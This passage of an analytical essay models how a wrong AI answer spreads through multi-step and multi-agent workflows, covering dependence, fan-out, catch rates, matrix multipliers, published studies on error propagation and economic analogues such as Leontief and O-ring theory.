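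Reasoning protects models less well when the mistake is an entire failed solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with incorrect draft solutions and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem again. The table gives simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all.

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
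|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Newer reasoning models still show some effect, but it was small in the two strongest models of late 2025 and large in the open-weight ones. The tests used problems that open-weight models sometimes failed, so the losses would probably be smaller on easier work. Cheng and colleagues took the drafts from open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were given another model's mistakes. This is closer to an agent receiving someone else's work than to self-conditioning in the strict sense.

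The result for Qwen3 need not conflict with the addition experiment, because the two tasks put different material in the context. In the addition task, a wrong running total does not affect the next lookup, and a model can do the next addition without considering how the total arose. A failed solution, however, contains a complete line of reasoning for the same problem. On a number puzzle where the structure of solutions is easy to compare, the models' attempts resembled a wrong draft more closely when they had seen it than when they started fresh. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks.

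A model can recognise a mistake and still fail to recover from it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks that benefit from step-by-step work, but less often on one test of logical reasoning. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models given their own failed program tended to write nearly the same program again. Asking them to reflect on the failure before trying again reduced the repetition. But for the smallest model, reflection still did 6.1 percentage points worse than starting again without the failed attempt.

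*FoE* (2026) traces errors within a model's reasoning as a family tree, in which a wrong value or assumption leads to further errors that reuse it. Correcting the original error greatly reduced new ones, but correcting a later error usually did not stop them from appearing, because the original was still in the context. In the Boeing workflow, if someone deletes the sentence about supply chains but leaves the $71.2 billion in the Analyst's notes, the next report that uses those notes can contain a new error based on that figure.

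## How is the damage multiplier calculated?

The simplest calculation gives the chance that a chain of steps contains any error at all. If each of n steps has the same error rate, g, and the errors are independent, then every step is right with probability (1 − g)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − g)^n

At an error rate of 9%, the chance of at least one error is 31% over four steps and 61% over ten. The formula doesn't account for whether an error lasts beyond the step where it arose or how much damage it does, and M depends on both. But people have drawn strong conclusions from the formula alone.

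### Whether long chains must fail

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue that language models are doomed to fail on long outputs, but something in the argument must be wrong, because models routinely write several coherent pages. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, illustrate the argument with an error rate of 1% per token. At that rate, a text of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts.

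Arbuzov and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat all tokens alike. Most tokens follow from grammar and the text so far, and a model rarely gets them wrong. A few key tokens, such as those that state a fact or make a logical connection, determine whether the text is right. In one study they cite, about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If only that 9% could go wrong in a text of 1,000 tokens, or 90 tokens, each still with a 1% chance of error, the text would be right about 40% of the time.

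That is a big improvement, but it only slows the decline. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and is right about 0.01% of the time. The decline is exponential unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, and that it may even stop growing once a text has settled the main facts. But they also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, which would mean the number grows in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

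The idea is still useful for workflows, but n in the formula should count only the steps that the final decision depends on. If it depends on four of ten steps, the chance of an error that could affect the decision is 31% rather than 61%.

The other reply to LeCun is that a model can repair its errors. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes repeated self-correction with two probabilities. Let s be the chance that a right answer stays right after another round, and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. After enough rounds, accuracy settles at

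r / (1 − s + r)

Suppose a model starts with 91% accuracy and repairs 30% of its wrong answers in each round. If it keeps 99% of its right answers, accuracy rises to about 97%. If it keeps only 95% of them, accuracy falls to about 86%, because it spoils more answers than it repairs. These values are only examples, but they show why the ability to repair errors doesn't guarantee that a long chain will succeed.

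Repairing an error also takes several abilities, which *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and producing a correct solution. If a model succeeded 80% of the time at each stage it reached, it would repair only 51% of its errors. The paper also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. If so, a better model would have a lower error rate, g, but might repair a smaller share of its errors.

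The chain formula gives the chance that an error occurs somewhere in the chain. Long chains fail at that rate only if nothing corrects errors along the way.

### The share of wrong outputs when there are checks

Anand and Singh put a check into the chain. As in their formula for inherited errors, let m be the share of a step's inputs that are wrong and c the catch rate. The share of its outputs that are wrong is

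g + (1 − g)(1 − c)m

That output is the next step's input, so the same formula applies again with the new m. The table starts from correct input and uses an error rate of 9%.

| Steps completed | Wrong outputs without checks | Wrong outputs with a 75% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 31.4% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 11.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 11.7% |

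The column without checks matches the chain formula. If every error carries over, an output is right only if no step so far has gone wrong. With checks, the share of wrong outputs soon stops rising. To find where it settles, set the share going into a step equal to the share coming out:

m = g + (1 − g)(1 − c)m

Collecting the terms in m gives

m = g / (g + c − gc)

For g = 0.09 and c = 0.75, this is 0.09 / 0.7725, or 11.7%. At that level, the checks remove errors as fast as the steps add them. The share reaches this level quickly because each step closes about 77% of the remaining gap.

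Chain length does not appear in the result, so any constant catch rate above zero keeps the share of wrong outputs below 100%, however long the chain. With a catch rate of 1%, though, that share would still settle at 91%. Better checking cannot push it below 9%, because these checks remove only inherited errors.

The 100% limit without checks also depends on every step adopting every wrong input. If each step adopts a wrong input with probability 0.9, the effect is the same as a 10% catch rate, and the share settles at about 50%. Even without a formal check, occasional rejection by later steps therefore makes a large difference over a long chain.

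But a constant catch rate is probably optimistic. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% on the Researcher's text to 50.9% on the Reviewer's. With a catch rate of 50.9% throughout, the share of wrong outputs would settle at about 16% instead of 11.7%.

### The loss from one error

Anand and Singh's formula mixes errors from many steps. To calculate M, we need to follow a single error and add up the losses it causes.

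Suppose a wrong output causes a loss of L0 at its own step. By the definition of dependence, each next step that uses it has an expected loss of w × L0. There are b such steps, so their combined expected loss is b × w × L0. Each of them passes on its loss in the same way to b more steps, which adds (b × w)^2 × L0. The steps k handoffs after the error have a combined expected loss of (b × w)^k × L0.

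Adding these losses from the original step to the last handoff, and dividing by L0, gives

M = 1 + bw + (bw)^2 + … + (bw)^d

The 1 at the start is the loss at the original step. In the running example, b is 2, w is 0.9 and d is 4. The stakes are $100 at every step, so the expected losses from one wrong market figure are as follows.

| Handoffs after the AI search answer | Uses of the answer | Chance that each is wrong | Expected loss |
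|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | $180 |
| 2 | 4 | 81% | $324 |
| 3 | 8 | 73% | $583 |
| 4 | 16 | 66% | $1,050 |
| Total | 31 | | $2,237 |

The total loss is 22.4 times the local loss, so M is 22.4. Since 9% of answers are wrong, the expected loss per answer is $9 if nobody uses the answer again, and $9 × 22.4, or about $201, when later steps are included. If each output had only one next step, b would be 1, M would be 4.1, and the expected loss per answer would be about $37.

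When bw is not exactly 1, a shorter formula gives the same result:

M = ((bw)^(d + 1) − 1) / (bw − 1)

The two analyses that use the market figure may not adopt the error independently. For example, the same model might write both, so that they nearly always adopt or reject it together. This does not change the expected loss, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but it does change how the losses vary. The firm more often has either no further loss or a very large one. A firm that could not survive the largest loss should therefore consider this variation as well as M.

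The calculation requires w to measure only the extra loss caused by an inherited error. Suppose that a later step adopts a wrong input 90% of the time but would make an error of its own 9% of the time anyway. If any error there costs the same $100, the inherited error adds nothing in those cases, so the dependence is 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. Using 0.82 instead of 0.9 in the chain without fan-out would lower M from 4.1 to 3.5. In the running example, the dependence of 0.9 already excludes any such overlap.

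If a check at a handoff catches a share c of wrong outputs, and the workflow discards or corrects them, the check multiplies the dependence w by 1 − c.

### Workflows of any shape

Real workflows rarely branch so evenly. One analysis may rely heavily on an AI search answer while another barely uses it, and both may feed the same decision. In that case, each link between two steps needs its own dependence value.

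Suppose a sales forecast and a pricing review both use a market figure, and a hiring plan uses the forecast and the review. The table gives illustrative dependences. Each number is the expected loss, in dollars, that one dollar of loss at the column's step passes to the row's step.

| To | From market figure | From sales forecast | From pricing review | From hiring plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market figure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
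| Sales forecast | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pricing review | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring plan | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

This table is a matrix, which we can call W. A wrong market figure passes on 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 times its local loss in one handoff. It can also reach the hiring plan in two handoffs, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through the forecast and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 through the pricing review. Adding these to the loss at the original step gives M = 1 + 1.4 + 0.77 = 3.17.

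Matrix multiplication does this bookkeeping automatically. Multiplying W by itself gives W^2, whose entries add up the contributions of all routes with two handoffs. W^3 does the same for three handoffs, and so on. The full calculation is

I + W + W^2 + … + W^L

Here I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the loss at the original step, and L is the number of handoffs on the longest route. M for an error at any step is the sum of that step's column in the result. In this example, M is 3.17 for the market figure, 1.8 for the forecast, 1.1 for the pricing review and 1 for the hiring plan. The earlier formula with b, w and d is the special case in which every link has the same dependence and every output has the same number of next steps.

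The same method works with a small change when a workflow contains a loop, such as a writer and a reviewer exchanging drafts. Yu and colleagues treat each turn as a separate step so that the routes have a definite end. A writer who produces three drafts therefore appears three times in the matrix.

Economists have used this algebra for much longer. In the 1930s, Wassily Leontief began to describe an economy by how much each industry buys from the others. An extra dollar of demand for cars increases demand for steel, which increases demand for coal. If each dollar of output requires 40 cents of inputs from other industries, total output rises by 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about $1.67. Leontief's output multiplier is the sum of a column in the corresponding matrix, just as M is here.

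In Leontief's calculation, demand travels back from a product to its suppliers, while an error in a workflow travels forward to the steps that use it. Leontief's sum also has no last term, because industries buy from each other in circles. Steelmakers need trucks, for example, and truck makers need steel. When the sum converges, it equals the inverse matrix (I − W)^(−1), and the same expression works for a workflow without loops. Anand and Singh use an inverse of this kind to find the share of each role's outputs that are wrong in a team, after adjusting each link for new errors and checks.

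Leontief's method also treats inputs as proportional to output, so twice as many cars need twice as much steel. Here, that means twice the loss at one step leads to twice the loss at the next. This can fail for AI errors because an analyst is more likely to notice a market size that is ten times too high than one that is 15% too high, even though the larger error might cause a huge loss if somebody used it. W is therefore best understood as an average over the kinds of error that a workflow usually produces.

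The sum over routes can also overstate M when routes meet, unless the dependences into each step reflect how it combines its inputs. Suppose that all four links in the hiring example had a dependence of 0.9, with $100 at stake at every step. Each of the two routes to the hiring plan would contribute 0.81, for a total of 1.62. This implies an expected loss of $162 at a step where only $100 is at stake. If the two routes carried the error independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 96%, so the expected loss could be at most about $96. M would then be 3.76 instead of 4.42. The running example doesn't have this problem because its routes never meet. Anand and Singh avoid it by having each output inherit from only one earlier output, chosen at random.

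### Estimating the strength of each link

The most direct way for a firm to get numbers for the matrix is to run the same workflow with and without an error and compare the results at every step. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

Each question gets one ordinary run and one with a planted error, such as a changed date or quantity. The model, the workflow and the other settings stay the same. The ordinary run doesn't have to be right, because the method measures only the difference between the two runs. A language model then compares each agent's input and output across the runs and scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

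From many such pairs, REPA estimates how strongly changes in earlier agents' outputs show up in each agent's input, and how strongly changes in that input show up in the agent's output. Multiplying the two estimates gives the strength of a link. Estimating them separately helps explain why a link is weak, since the agent may never receive the altered claim, or may receive it and ignore it.

Each link has four scores at each end, so REPA represents it with a small matrix instead of one number. The matrix can include effects of one score on another, such as a factual error in one agent's output making the next agent's output less relevant. REPA then adds up the contributions of all routes through the workflow, as in the matrix formula above.

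Yu and colleagues tested whether the estimated links could predict how a whole workflow would respond to a planted error. They fitted REPA on one set of questions, then predicted the response on other questions from only the workflow's structure and the size of the change at the point where they planted the error. The tests covered three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow, including ones in which agents work in sequence, vote or debate. The questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from several documents.

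They compared predicted and measured susceptibility using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across the three models, the correlation averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the change in the final output directly from the size of the planted change. Knowing how each agent responds therefore gives a much better idea of which conditions let errors through.

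REPA was less successful at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. In a wider test on ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, but the error in predicted size varied a lot. It averaged 0.02 for questions about DNA and 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, even though REPA ranked the conditions well in both. A firm could use such a ranking to decide which workflow to examine first, but not to calculate an expected loss.

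Another weakness is that, in the main prediction test, the researchers gave the scoring model information about which error they had planted and instructed it to ignore this. This might have made the scores at different steps more consistent than they should be, but it is less likely to explain REPA's advantage over direct regression, because both methods used the same scores.

REPA measures changes in content, not money or task failure. An answer can change a lot without becoming wrong, and one changed digit can be very expensive. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers separately. When a planted factual error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Even then, many answers that would have been right without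 the error must have stayed right.

Yu and colleagues also used paired runs to find faults. They disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes throughout the workflow. A REPA-based method found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that ignored changes inherited from earlier agents. In another test, they disabled one or two agents and let each method restore one agent's original instructions. Using REPA to choose the agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact workflow's 32%. But the disabled agents produced placeholders, which are much easier to trace than plausible wrong answers.

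REPA was also used to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. Giving them to that agent alone raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

A firm could adapt paired runs to estimate M by recording losses instead of changes in content. It would plant a realistic error in an AI search answer, run the workflow with and without it, and work out what each step's output would cost the firm in both cases. The difference at each step is the extra loss, which excludes losses from errors the step would have made anyway. The firm would need a fair number of runs. When Yu and colleagues tested measurement stability, the range of their estimates was about a fifth as wide with 100 measurements per agent as with five, and 150 measurements narrowed it only a little more. Pricing the losses would probably be harder than making the runs,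 since somebody has to decide what a wrong hiring plan costs.

### Why 17.2 is not a damage multiplier

People who don't have their own measurements may be tempted to use a published multiplier, especially the 17.2 or 4.4 from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study of AI agent teams by researchers at Google and MIT. Google's January 2026 announcement of the study described error amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". It reported that independent agents amplified errors by 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. By that description, the figures sound almost exactly like M.

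The 17.2 multiplier can't simply mean that a team fails 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. Based on the paper's success rates, a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only about 1.9 times as many.

The confusion comes from the paper itself. The December 2025 version defined error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, but reported values as high as 17.2. The revised version keeps that ratio as a task-level measure and assigns the values of 17.2 and 4.4 to a separate trace-level measure, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in execution logs. They intend it to show how coordination failures compound as agents interact, but they give no formula for it.

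The table compares the trace-level factors with the failure ratios implied by the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that message each other | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
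| Coordinator and some direct messages | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents failed only 18% more often. Agents that messaged each other had the second-highest trace-level factor but the lowest failure rate, so the factor is a poor guide to how often a team fails.

It is also hard to see how errors could have multiplied from agent to agent in the independent arrangement, because those agents worked in parallel and exchanged no messages. The only handoff came at the end, when their results were combined. Elsewhere, the paper reports that factual errors rose by 4.6% in this arrangement and fell by an average of 22.7% in arrangements with some form of cross-checking. These figures support the paper's more modest conclusion that cross-checking helps.

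The revised analysis gives further reason not to rely on the factor. Across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, the factor had no detectable effect on performance by itself (p = 0.658). Some evidence linked a high factor to worse results on tasks where a single agent already did well. But the researchers assigned one value to each arrangement and used it for every task, so the analysis can't easily separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

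The task-level ratio is not M either, because a team could fail no more often than a single agent and still have a large M if its rare errors spread widely.

The 17.2 figure does not measure loss, and it comes from a different kind of system. Using it as M in the running example would still give a plausible-looking expected loss of about $155 per answer, close to the $201 calculated from the example's own figures.

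## How does the damage grow as more depends on the output?

In the running example, a wrong AI search answer causes 22.4 times its local loss. This multiplier, M, is very sensitive to dependence and would be only 5 if dependence were 0.5 instead of 0.9. The table keeps the fan-out at 2 and varies dependence and depth.

| Dependence, w | b × w | M at depth 4 | M at depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
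| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 247 |

When b × w is small, most of the damage happens at the original step. With a dependence of 0.1, that step accounts for 80% of the total loss, and going from four handoffs to eight adds almost nothing. While b × w stays small, the loss at later steps is roughly proportional to dependence. For every $100 lost at the original step, later steps lose about $11 at a dependence of 0.05 and $25 at a dependence of 0.1.

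When b × w is greater than one, each level of the workflow loses more than the level before it, so the deepest level has the largest share of the loss. In the running example, the 16 uses at the last level account for 47% of the loss. An error must cross four handoffs to reach that level, so the loss there is proportional to w^4. M therefore grows roughly as dependence to the power of the depth once b × w is well above one.

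This rule also has an exact version. A 1% increase in dependence raises M by about D%, where D is the average number of handoffs between the original error and each dollar of loss. At a dependence of 0.1 and depth 4, D is 0.25. At a dependence of 0.9, D is 3.0 at depth 4 and 6.8 at depth 8.

A small mistake in estimating dependence can therefore cause a large error in M. A firm that estimated its dependence at 0.8 when it was really 0.9 would calculate an M of 15.8 instead of 22.4 at depth 4, and 113 instead of 247 at depth 8.

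Fan-out has the same effect as dependence, because the formula contains only their product. Three uses of each output with a dependence of 0.6 give the same M as two uses with a dependence of 0.9. If the running example had three uses of each output instead of two, M would be 84. A single chain would also have an M of 84 if the stakes tripled at every step, since w would be 2.7. A workflow with no fan-out can be as dangerous as a branching one if it ends in a big decision.

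The effect of adding handoffs depends on whether b × w is below, equal to or above one. Below one, M can never exceed 1 / (1 − b × w), so M for a single chain with a dependence of 0.9 stays below 10 however long the chain gets. At exactly one, each extra handoff adds 1 to M. Above one, each extra handoff multiplies M by about b × w, and a fifth handoff in the running example would raise M from 22.4 to 41. For any workflow that ends, M is finite and changes gradually as b × w passes one.

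The formula behind these results assumes the same dependence at every handoff, which is probably wrong for real workflows. In Singh and Pawar's workflow, many more altered figures dropped out at the Writer's step than at the Analyst's. If dependence in the running example fell steadily from 0.9 at the first handoff to 0.6 at the fourth, M would be 14.6.

### Adding more readers

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the effect of fan-out with a real model. They connected six copies of grok-4.3, giving each agent two, four or five neighbours. Using 36 made-up questions with two possible answers, they planted a wrong answer at one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

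| Neighbours | Neighbours that adopted the error (average) | Share of neighbours that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The number of agents that adopted the error rose in exact proportion to the number of neighbours, as the formula implies, but the experiment's design largely guaranteed this. Each agent had its own source with a displayed reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while a neighbour's wrong report was shown at 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model went with whichever had the higher displayed reliability. Two of the six agents had sources below 0.80, so a third of the neighbours adopted the error on average. The experiment confirms the formula, but Niu and colleagues point out that it does not estimate how readily a model believes a false claim in ordinary work.

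For 12 of the questions, they let the error spread until it stopped. On average it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. With four neighbours, each error initially produced 1.33 more, which would lead to endless growth in a large enough workflow. Here the spread stopped because the remaining agents had better sources of their own. M stops growing once every agent that would adopt an error has done so.

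Adding recipients might not increase the spread of an error if the sender then has less influence on each one. Niu and colleagues prove that if a sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its recipients, the number of connections doesn't affect whether a new error starts to multiply. This could apply to an agent with a fixed budget for messages, but not to a report that goes to ten people instead of five, because all ten get the same wrong figure in full.

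Cutting connections also makes it harder for agents to use each other's answers to correct their own. In an illustration with 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, Niu and colleagues calculate that an agent needs answers from 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. But when they set the chance that an agent adopts an error it is exposed to at two-thirds, errors multiply in every network with that many connections. The voting calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same model probably don't, so they would gain less from voting.

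### The threshold for spreading

Where agents exchange messages back and forth, there is no last step, and an error may either die out or take over. Xie and colleagues write their condition for early spread as

adoption strength × largest eigenvalue > recovery rate

The adoption strength is their propagation probability, and the recovery rate is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round.

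The **largest eigenvalue** measures how fast copies of a claim would multiply if every agent believed everything it read. Suppose five agents each start with one copy, and in every round each agent receives one copy for every copy held by the agents it reads. If they all read each other, each agent receives copies from four others, so the number of copies quadruples every round and the eigenvalue is 4. If four agents communicate only through a central hub, the number quadruples every two rounds, so the eigenvalue is 2. In a one-way chain, the copies move along and drop off the end, so the eigenvalue is 0.

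Xie and colleagues fitted the adoption strength and recovery rate to experiments with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per layout. The table adds the eigenvalue for each layout.

| Layout | Adoption strength | Recovery rate | Largest eigenvalue | Agents reached by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered (a one-way chain) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Centralised (a hub) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
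| Decentralised (all-to-all) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The centralised and decentralised layouts are far above the threshold. In the decentralised layout, the product is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 60 times the recovery rate. The layered layout is below the threshold because one factor is zero, which makes the product zero, yet the item still reached 92% of the agents.

This happens because the eigenvalue measures growth that could continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. A one-way chain has no loop, since no agent gets an item back after passing it on. The running example has no loops either, so its largest eigenvalue is also zero, even though its M is 22.4. The threshold is useful for agents that debate or revise each other's work, but it can't show that a one-way workflow is safe. To judge that, a firm needs to know the workflow's dependence, fan-out and depth.

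The same problem affects *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which combines the adoption probabilities and the connections in one matrix. False claims then fade if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one and can grow if it is above one. The paper limits the error remaining after t rounds to the starting amount times the eigenvalue to the power t. A one-way chain has a largest eigenvalue of zero, so the limit would be zero after one round, even though the error has just reached the second agent.

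The fitted adoption strengths also need some care, because Xie and colleagues tracked the spread of a random, meaningless codeword rather than a false claim. They counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. This gives a clean signal for fitting the model, but it measures copying rather than adoption in the sense of using a claim as a premise. Using a codeword also makes the low recovery rates less surprising, since an agent has no reason to correct one.

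The strengths also vary between layouts, so they don't measure only how readily an agent copies. Each strength applies to a single message. At 0.37 per message, an agent that reads four carriers has about an 84% chance of picking up the codeword in a round. A firm would need to test its own workflow before using 0.92 or 0.37 as its value of w.

A single eigenvalue for a whole network also does not account for where an error starts. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two software frameworks in which a manager agent coordinates several workers. Errors that started with the manager reached 100% of the agents in both frameworks, while those that started with a worker reached 15.9% in one and 9.7% in the other.

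In small networks, the threshold isn't a sharp boundary, because luck in the first few exchanges makes a big difference. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever an error reached at least seven of them. When each error initially led to 0.64 others on average, 4.6% of the simulations had an outbreak. At 1.20, 19.6% did. At 2.4, about 42% of the errors still died out before reaching seven agents.

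In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) found a case where ranking layouts by eigenvalue gave the wrong order. They had a small Qwen2.5 model update a set of values over 12 steps. The chain had the smallest eigenvalue but the largest cumulative error (2,094), compared with 1,241 when four agents critiqued each other and voted, and 1,184 when a judge combined four proposals.

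They attribute this to the chain having only one agent per step, so nothing averaged out new mistakes. If four agents make independent mistakes, averaging their answers should halve the typical error, which is close to what happened. That advantage comes from a lower rate of new errors, g, not from weaker inheritance. When Parks and Alharthi shifted the starting value by 15, the final value changed by an average of 238 in the chain, 247 in the voting layout and 444 in the layout with a judge, so the chain was the least sensitive to an inherited error. Some of those changes probably reflect random variation between runs, and testing three layouts with one small model can't establish a general rule.

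### When one bad part spoils the rest

So far, each step has lost value only through its own share of the error, but sometimes a single bad part makes all the good parts worthless. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this kind of production after the O-rings, the seals that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the malfunction of one type destroyed it.

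In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and the quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives it on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw that always takes 5% off its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

n × B × q1 × q2 × … × qn

where B is the output per task if everyone performs perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75%, and extra workers on one task can't make up for poor work on another.

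Suppose a board report has ten sections, each with $100 of work in it and an independent 9% chance of being wrong. If any wrong section makes the whole report useless, the report fails 61% of the time and the expected loss is $611. If a wrong section spoiled only itself, the expected loss would be $90.

Here M depends on the quality of everything else. If the other nine sections are right, an error in the tenth turns a $100 loss into a $1,000 loss, so M is 10. But if each of the others has a 9% chance of being wrong, they are all right only 43% of the time. The rest of the time the report is already useless and an error in the tenth section adds no loss, so on average M is about 4.3. Improving the rest of a workflow can therefore make a given mistake more costly, because the mistake ruins more good work.

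This also breaks the rule that the expected loss of a workflow is the sum of g × L0 × M over its steps. For the board report, that sum is about $385, well below the true expected loss of $611. When two sections are wrong, fixing only one would not have saved the report, so the calculation attributes the loss to neither error. A firm with this kind of product should calculate the chance that the whole product fails instead of adding up the damage from each error.

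For tasks done in sequence, Kremer reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the rest of this analysis: the best workers should do the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable inputs. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable.

Workers in this version notice a mistake before the next stage begins. If each of the four stages costs $100, a mistake in the first wastes $100 and a mistake in the last wastes $400. If nobody notices until the end, a mistake at any stage wastes the full $400. An early error is among the least damaging if somebody catches it immediately, but early AI errors are especially damaging because they tend to go unnoticed.

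Kremer supports the theory with facts about economies, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks, but accepts that each fact could have other causes. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb extend the theory to machines. In their model, a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the others, so automating one task changes the benefit of automating the rest. The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of how AI errors spoil good work.

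In the closest evidence from AI agents, Duan and colleagues found that recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete a task, as we would expect if a single remaining error can ruin the task.

Spoilage and spread can also occur together. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others. In it, firms depend on one another's products, which account for about half of revenue. In a simple Leontief sum, each dollar of lost output would then lead to a total loss of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or $2. The paper combines this kind of multiplier with inputs that are hard to replace, so a problem anywhere in a production chain can reduce output a lot.

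In many uses of an AI answer, an error does much less damage. If an analyst averages four estimates of a market's size and one is 20% too high, the average is only 5% too high. How the later steps combine their inputs determines whether a report is more like the shuttle or the average, and people in the firm can usually tell which without an experiment.

### Stocks and substitutes

Engineers have a well-developed method for studying failures that spread between industries. Haimes and Jiang introduced it in 2001 in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, which adapts Leontief's model of the economy to infrastructure such as power grids and transport. They treat the linear version as a first approximation to a more general model of risk. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (2005) develops the theory further and notes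 that a model built on Leontief's can use data the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes on how much industries buy from each other.

**Inoperability** is the share of its planned output that a sector fails to deliver. If q is the list of inoperabilities, A* contains the strength of each sector's dependence on the others, and c* is the initial loss of demand, then

q = A*q + c*

The solution is q = (I − A*)^(−1) c*, and calculating M uses the same kind of inverse matrix. Barker and Santos's *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* illustrates the method with two sectors that produce $1 million and $2 million a day. On their figures, each dollar of demand that the larger sector loses reduces the two sectors' combined output by about $1.45. This corresponds to an M of 1.45, which is small because each sector depends only moderately on the other.

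They also add stocks of finished goods. Suppose a disaster stops 15% of the larger sector's production, and production then gradually recovers. Without stocks, the two sectors together lose $2.15 million over 30 days. If the larger sector has $400,000 of goods in storage, the loss falls to $1.64 million. The stock covers a little more than one day of lost production, but by the time it runs out, some of the damage has been repaired and less of the disruption reaches the other sector.

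One firm's inventory can also protect other firms. In a second calculation, Barker and Santos used US data for 15 sectors and assumed that each lost 20% of its production capacity. Giving inventory to manufacturing, wholesale and retail also reduced disruption in sectors without any, such as agriculture, mining and utilities. There was no noticeable benefit for construction and health care.

An AI workflow can also have stocks and substitutes, such as last year's verified market figure or a second data provider. They work well when an AI service is down, because people can see that the answer is missing and use the alternative. But a wrong answer arrives on time and looks normal, so nobody has a reason to look for a replacement. A substitute reduces damage from wrong answers only if people consult it routinely or discover the error in time to switch.

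The evidence is also weaker for AI workflows, which have no equivalent of the national accounts that economists use to estimate the links between industries. Yu and colleagues' paired runs can measure the links in one workflow at a time. For now, how much a stock of verified figures would reduce w is an assumption that each firm would have to test.

### When many users share one source

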